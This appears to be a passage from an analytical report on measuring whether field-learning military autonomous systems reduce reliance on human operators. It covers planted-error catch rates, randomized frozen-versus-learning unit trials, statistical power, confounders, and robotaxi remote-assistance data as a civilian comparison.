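The calculation assumes that every intervention fixes a real error, but operators also step in when they don't need to. If a quarter of the original four interventions were needless, the machine made 3.3 errors an hour, of which the operator missed 0.33. Missed errors would have doubled since. If half of the later interventions were needless instead, missed errors would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.33 an hour. Reviewers can reduce this uncertainty by watching recordings of interventions and judging whether the machine was about to make a mistake, ideally without knowing which software version it was running.

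Errors also differ in importance, so the figures for each kind should stay separate. Otherwise, improvements in driving could hide worse decisions about targets.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Logs record the errors that operators caught but may not show the ones they missed. To measure both, testers can insert a false alert into the operator's queue, such as a picture of a tractor that the software appears to have labelled as a gun, and record whether the operator rejects it. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag.

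If operators catch 45 of 50 planted errors before a series of updates and 30 of 50 afterwards, the catch rate has fallen from 90% to 60%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96% before the updates and between 46% and 72% after. Those ranges do not overlap, so 50 errors in each period are enough to detect a fall that large. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 planted errors in each period.

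The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the current version makes. If testers keep planting farm trailers after an update has changed the model's weaknesses, the crew will catch the errors they already know to look for, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a real launcher the software fails to mark, because an operator who only answers alerts will never see them.

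Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Operators pay more attention when they expect tests, and may stop looking for errors when they rarely see one. If a machine makes two mistakes a day and testers plant 20 more, the operator's work is less monotonous than usual. Testers can spread a few planted errors over many shifts, but collecting 50 will then take longer.

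Nobody should plant a false target in a live attack. Exercises and recorded video are safer. Even there, the software must remove each planted alert before it reaches a weapon. It must also keep the operator's responses to these alerts out of the training data, or the next version will learn from the planted errors as if the system had made them.

### Running learning and frozen units side by side

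Even if the machines make fewer errors, operators still catch 90% of those errors, and the unit needs fewer people, learning might not be the cause. To find out, an armed force could pair units with similar missions, equipment and experience, then toss a coin to decide which unit's machines keep learning and which stay on their original version.

The frozen units show how the intervention rate would have changed without learning, since both groups' crews gain experience and face the same weather and enemy. If interventions fall from 4 an hour to 2 in the learning units and to 3 in the frozen ones, learning accounts for about half of the learning units' improvement.

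A frozen group can also reveal a benefit that a before-and-after count would miss. If the enemy changes its camouflage, interventions might stay at 4 an hour in the learning units but rise to 6 in the frozen ones. Learning would then have prevented 2 interventions an hour, even though the rate in the learning units did not change.

A third group of units would receive the developer's updates, but nothing trained on field data. This group is useful because developers also improve software without field data, for example by designing a better network or adding artificial images. If interventions ended at 3 an hour in the frozen units, 2 in the third group and 1.5 in units with both the developer's improvements and field learning, then field learning accounted for a reduction of only 0.5 interventions an hour.

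Commanders at war may refuse to leave some units with old software, especially if it has started to miss targets. They could stagger the rollout instead. With 12 units, three chosen at random could switch to the learning software each month. In each of the first three months, analysts would compare the units that had switched with those still waiting. By the fourth month every unit would have switched, leaving none for comparison, so detecting any slow loss of skill would require a separate study.

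Fleet learning, in which a shared model spreads what one unit learns to every machine, complicates the design. The frozen units must not receive the updates. A bad update can also affect all the learning units at once, so twenty units that share a model provide less independent evidence than twenty that learn separately.

Every log entry must identify the software version the machine was running. If the model updates during missions, the machine could save a copy of it at the start and end of each mission and whenever an operator intervenes. Investigators could later test the saved copies against one another.

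### Other causes of a fall

Random assignment should spread most outside influences evenly between the groups. When an armed force has only its old records, analysts have to look for those influences one at a time.

| Other cause | How it can reduce interventions | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easier missions | Machines meet fewer problems | Rates within each grade of difficulty |
| Better central releases | Developers fix faults without using field data | Version records and the source of each change |
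| Jamming | Operators lose the link and cannot step in | Interventions per hour with a working link |
| Policy changes | New orders tell operators to accept more of the software's choices | Dates of orders and changes in refusals |
| Tired operators | People miss errors they would normally catch | Shift lengths and catch rates by hour |

Jamming can be particularly misleading because it makes a drone seem to need less help when operators simply can't reach it. An operator who intervenes four times per connected hour will intervene only once per flight hour if the link works for a quarter of the flight.

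Some of these causes can also hide a real improvement. If an armed force trusts its machines more and sends them on harder missions, operators may intervene just as often even though the machines have become much better. Analysts therefore need the same checks when they find no change.

### How many hours are enough?

Suppose a frozen unit has 40 interventions and a learning unit has 25 in the same number of hours. This looks like a clear 37.5% reduction. For two counts of independent events over equal periods, a standard test is:

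z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 15 / 8.06 ≈ 1.9

If learning had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, a z of at least 1.96.

Doubling the hours at the same rates would give 80 interventions against 50 and a z of about 2.6. But interventions often come in clusters. For example, one storm might cause ten takeovers in an afternoon. If clustering doubles the variance of the original counts, their z drops from about 1.9 to 1.3. Analysts can allow for this by comparing whole units or missions instead of treating each takeover as separate evidence.

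Detecting smaller effects requires much longer trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, the frozen group would need about 350 interventions, even without clustering. That takes about 90 hours at four interventions an hour but 350 hours at one an hour, so further improvement becomes harder to show as the machines get better.

Serious errors are rarer still. If the frozen units attack four wrong targets and the learning units attack two, z is only 0.8. A field trial can therefore show that learning saves labour long before it can show whether learning increases or reduces attacks on wrong targets. Most of the evidence on those attacks has to come from planted errors and recorded test images.

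### Robotaxis as a civilian test

Robotaxi companies have already tried to run thousands of vehicles with few remote staff. The vehicles face no enemy, and other road users can see many of their mistakes. If public data cannot show how much human help these vehicles need, armed forces will probably have to publish better data to show how much theirs need.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the American company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The number of vehicles per agent depends on which vehicles are counted. The whole fleet gives a ratio of about 43, but some of those vehicles were parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to about 340 miles per agent-hour. If a taxi averages 15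 miles an hour in city traffic, each agent was supporting about 23 moving vehicles.

Neither ratio measures how often the cars needed help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, said only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In its reply, which the senator's office published in the same file, Waymo said that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no figure and did not separate learning from other engineering.

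Waymo also argues, reasonably, that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance. Its cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Counting requests would therefore exaggerate human involvement. It would be more accurate to count agents' answers, but an answer may be wrong.

Human intervention can also cause errors. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no collision, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. In a log of interventions, this would look like a successful request with a prompt answer. But the agent's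 answer led to the error, so reviewers have to check whether each intervention helped.

Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Tesla's supervisors audit a random sample of help requests. These checks resemble a catch rate, but they cover only requests for help. Waymo's agents do not continuously watch the cars, so they cannot catch a mistake that a car makes without asking for help. An armed force that copied these checks could report excellent scores for its operators while knowing little about the errors its machines failed to flag.

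California has published a different measure, disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control during testing because of a technical failure or another concern. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to SCVNews, the total was 4,498,066 miles the year before, down from more than nine million the year before that. The rules did not require companies to report disengagements under deployment permits, so a company's most mature service could disappear from the figures when it moved from testing to deployment.

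Nuro's results show how hard the measure is to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the state's data to report that the company averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but 646 in 2025. Its drivers were taking over about three times as often per mile. The software might have got worse, or Nuro might have moved to harder roads or told its drivers to be more cautious. The department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

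The mix of miles driven with and without passengers can also distort the rate of requests per mile. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Some requests to Waymo's agents are about whether a car is occupied or clean. If most of those requests come from passenger trips, adding empty miles would lower the rate without any change in the driving.

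California replaced disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) instead lists reports on hard braking, system failures, miles travelled, collisions and immobilised vehicles, with different requirements for testing and commercial service. The first quarterly reports were due on 30 September. The new reports are better evidence of failures on the road, and a regulator can check some of them independently. But none of the listed reports counts requests for remote help, so outsiders still cannot calculate how much human work each vehicle needs.

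Robotaxis also show work moving to other jobs. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, found that automation had transformed the operator's role without eliminating it. In the group's later research, described by Salvador (2026) in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, some driving tasks were spread across several jobs and others formed new ones, such as remote assistance and field response. A related model estimated that robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. That is a large reduction, but far less than the near-total cut an empty driver's seat suggests. The estimate also depends on assumed staffing ratios.

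Waymo's growth may soon provide a better test of staffing. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo managed with 200 and did not move the work to other staff, each car would need less remote labour. But without a fleet running frozen software for comparison, the figures would not show how much of the reduction came from learning.

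### What outsiders could observe

Most people will never see a military intervention log. They can look for changes in public documents, although each kind has its own weaknesses.

Staffing tables list the posts that a unit is supposed to have. A fall in operator posts would suggest less reliance on people if the number of machines stayed the same and no analyst or maintenance posts were added elsewhere. Real units are often short of people, so rosters are needed to check how many operators they actually have. If new operators spend much less of their training flying by hand, the force is probably relying less on people to take over, and it may find it harder to return to human control.

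Procurement requirements may be the earliest evidence, because armed forces write them years before a machine enters service. A contract for vehicles that one person can run in groups of ten shows an intention to use fewer operators per machine. A requirement to retrain those vehicles on their own recordings would link the planned reduction to learning. Doctrine can also signal a change, but it may describe plans that are never carried out.

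Test reports could provide much stronger evidence if they included the number of operators, the software versions and the results of surprise takeovers. Accident inquiries can reconstruct what an operator saw and how much time they had to act, as the Austin inquiry did with the question and the reply. But inquiries cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often supervision works.

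The timing of cuts in operator numbers helps to show whether learning caused them. If a force made the cuts before its machines had learned anything in the field, learning did not make them possible, although the expectation of learning might have encouraged them. Learning is a more plausible cause if the cuts followed several rounds of retraining and the force cited results from those rounds.

Verification between rival states is harder. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show what a military AI system will do. An inspector standing behind a drone operator could not tell whether the drone's model was still changing. A state could let inspectors compare a digital fingerprint of the software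 at each visit. A changed fingerprint would show that the software had been updated, but not whether the update affected steering or the choice of targets.

### Reading the results

The table compares learning units with frozen ones on missions of equal difficulty. In the table, supervision means the catch rate, the share of force decisions that a person could have changed, and success in taking back control.

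| Result | Machine errors | Interventions | Staff hours per mission, including support | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful automation | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | As good or better |
| Weakened supervision | Fewer or unchanged | Fewer | Fewer or unchanged | Worse |
| Work moved elsewhere | Fewer | Fewer | About the same, with fewer operators and more support staff | As good or better |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

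Learning could save labour and weaken supervision at the same time. A commander might reasonably accept operators catching a smaller share of the machine's errors if fewer errors went uncorrected overall. For example, if errors fell from 4.4 an hour to 0.5, a 60% catch rate would leave only 0.2 an hour uncorrected. But a crew that could no longer take back control would still be unprepared for a software failure.

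The claim that field learning gradually reduces reliance on operators would be false for a particular kind of machine if, after several rounds of updates, the learning units still needed as much human work as the frozen ones. The trial would have to be long enough to detect a saving that mattered, since 40 interventions in one group and 25 in the other are too few to rule out a large effect or establish a small one. If only the first update saved labour, learning would have reduced reliance once, but not gradually.

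Learning could cut labour without weakening supervision. This would be true if crews shrank because of learning but still caught the same share of errors, could change as many decisions and took back control just as well. If a unit could restore its old crew within weeks and perform as well as before, the change would not be hard to reverse. Each kind of machine needs its own trial, because a supply vehicle that learns to drive around fallen branches provides almost no evidence about a drone that learns to recognise guns.
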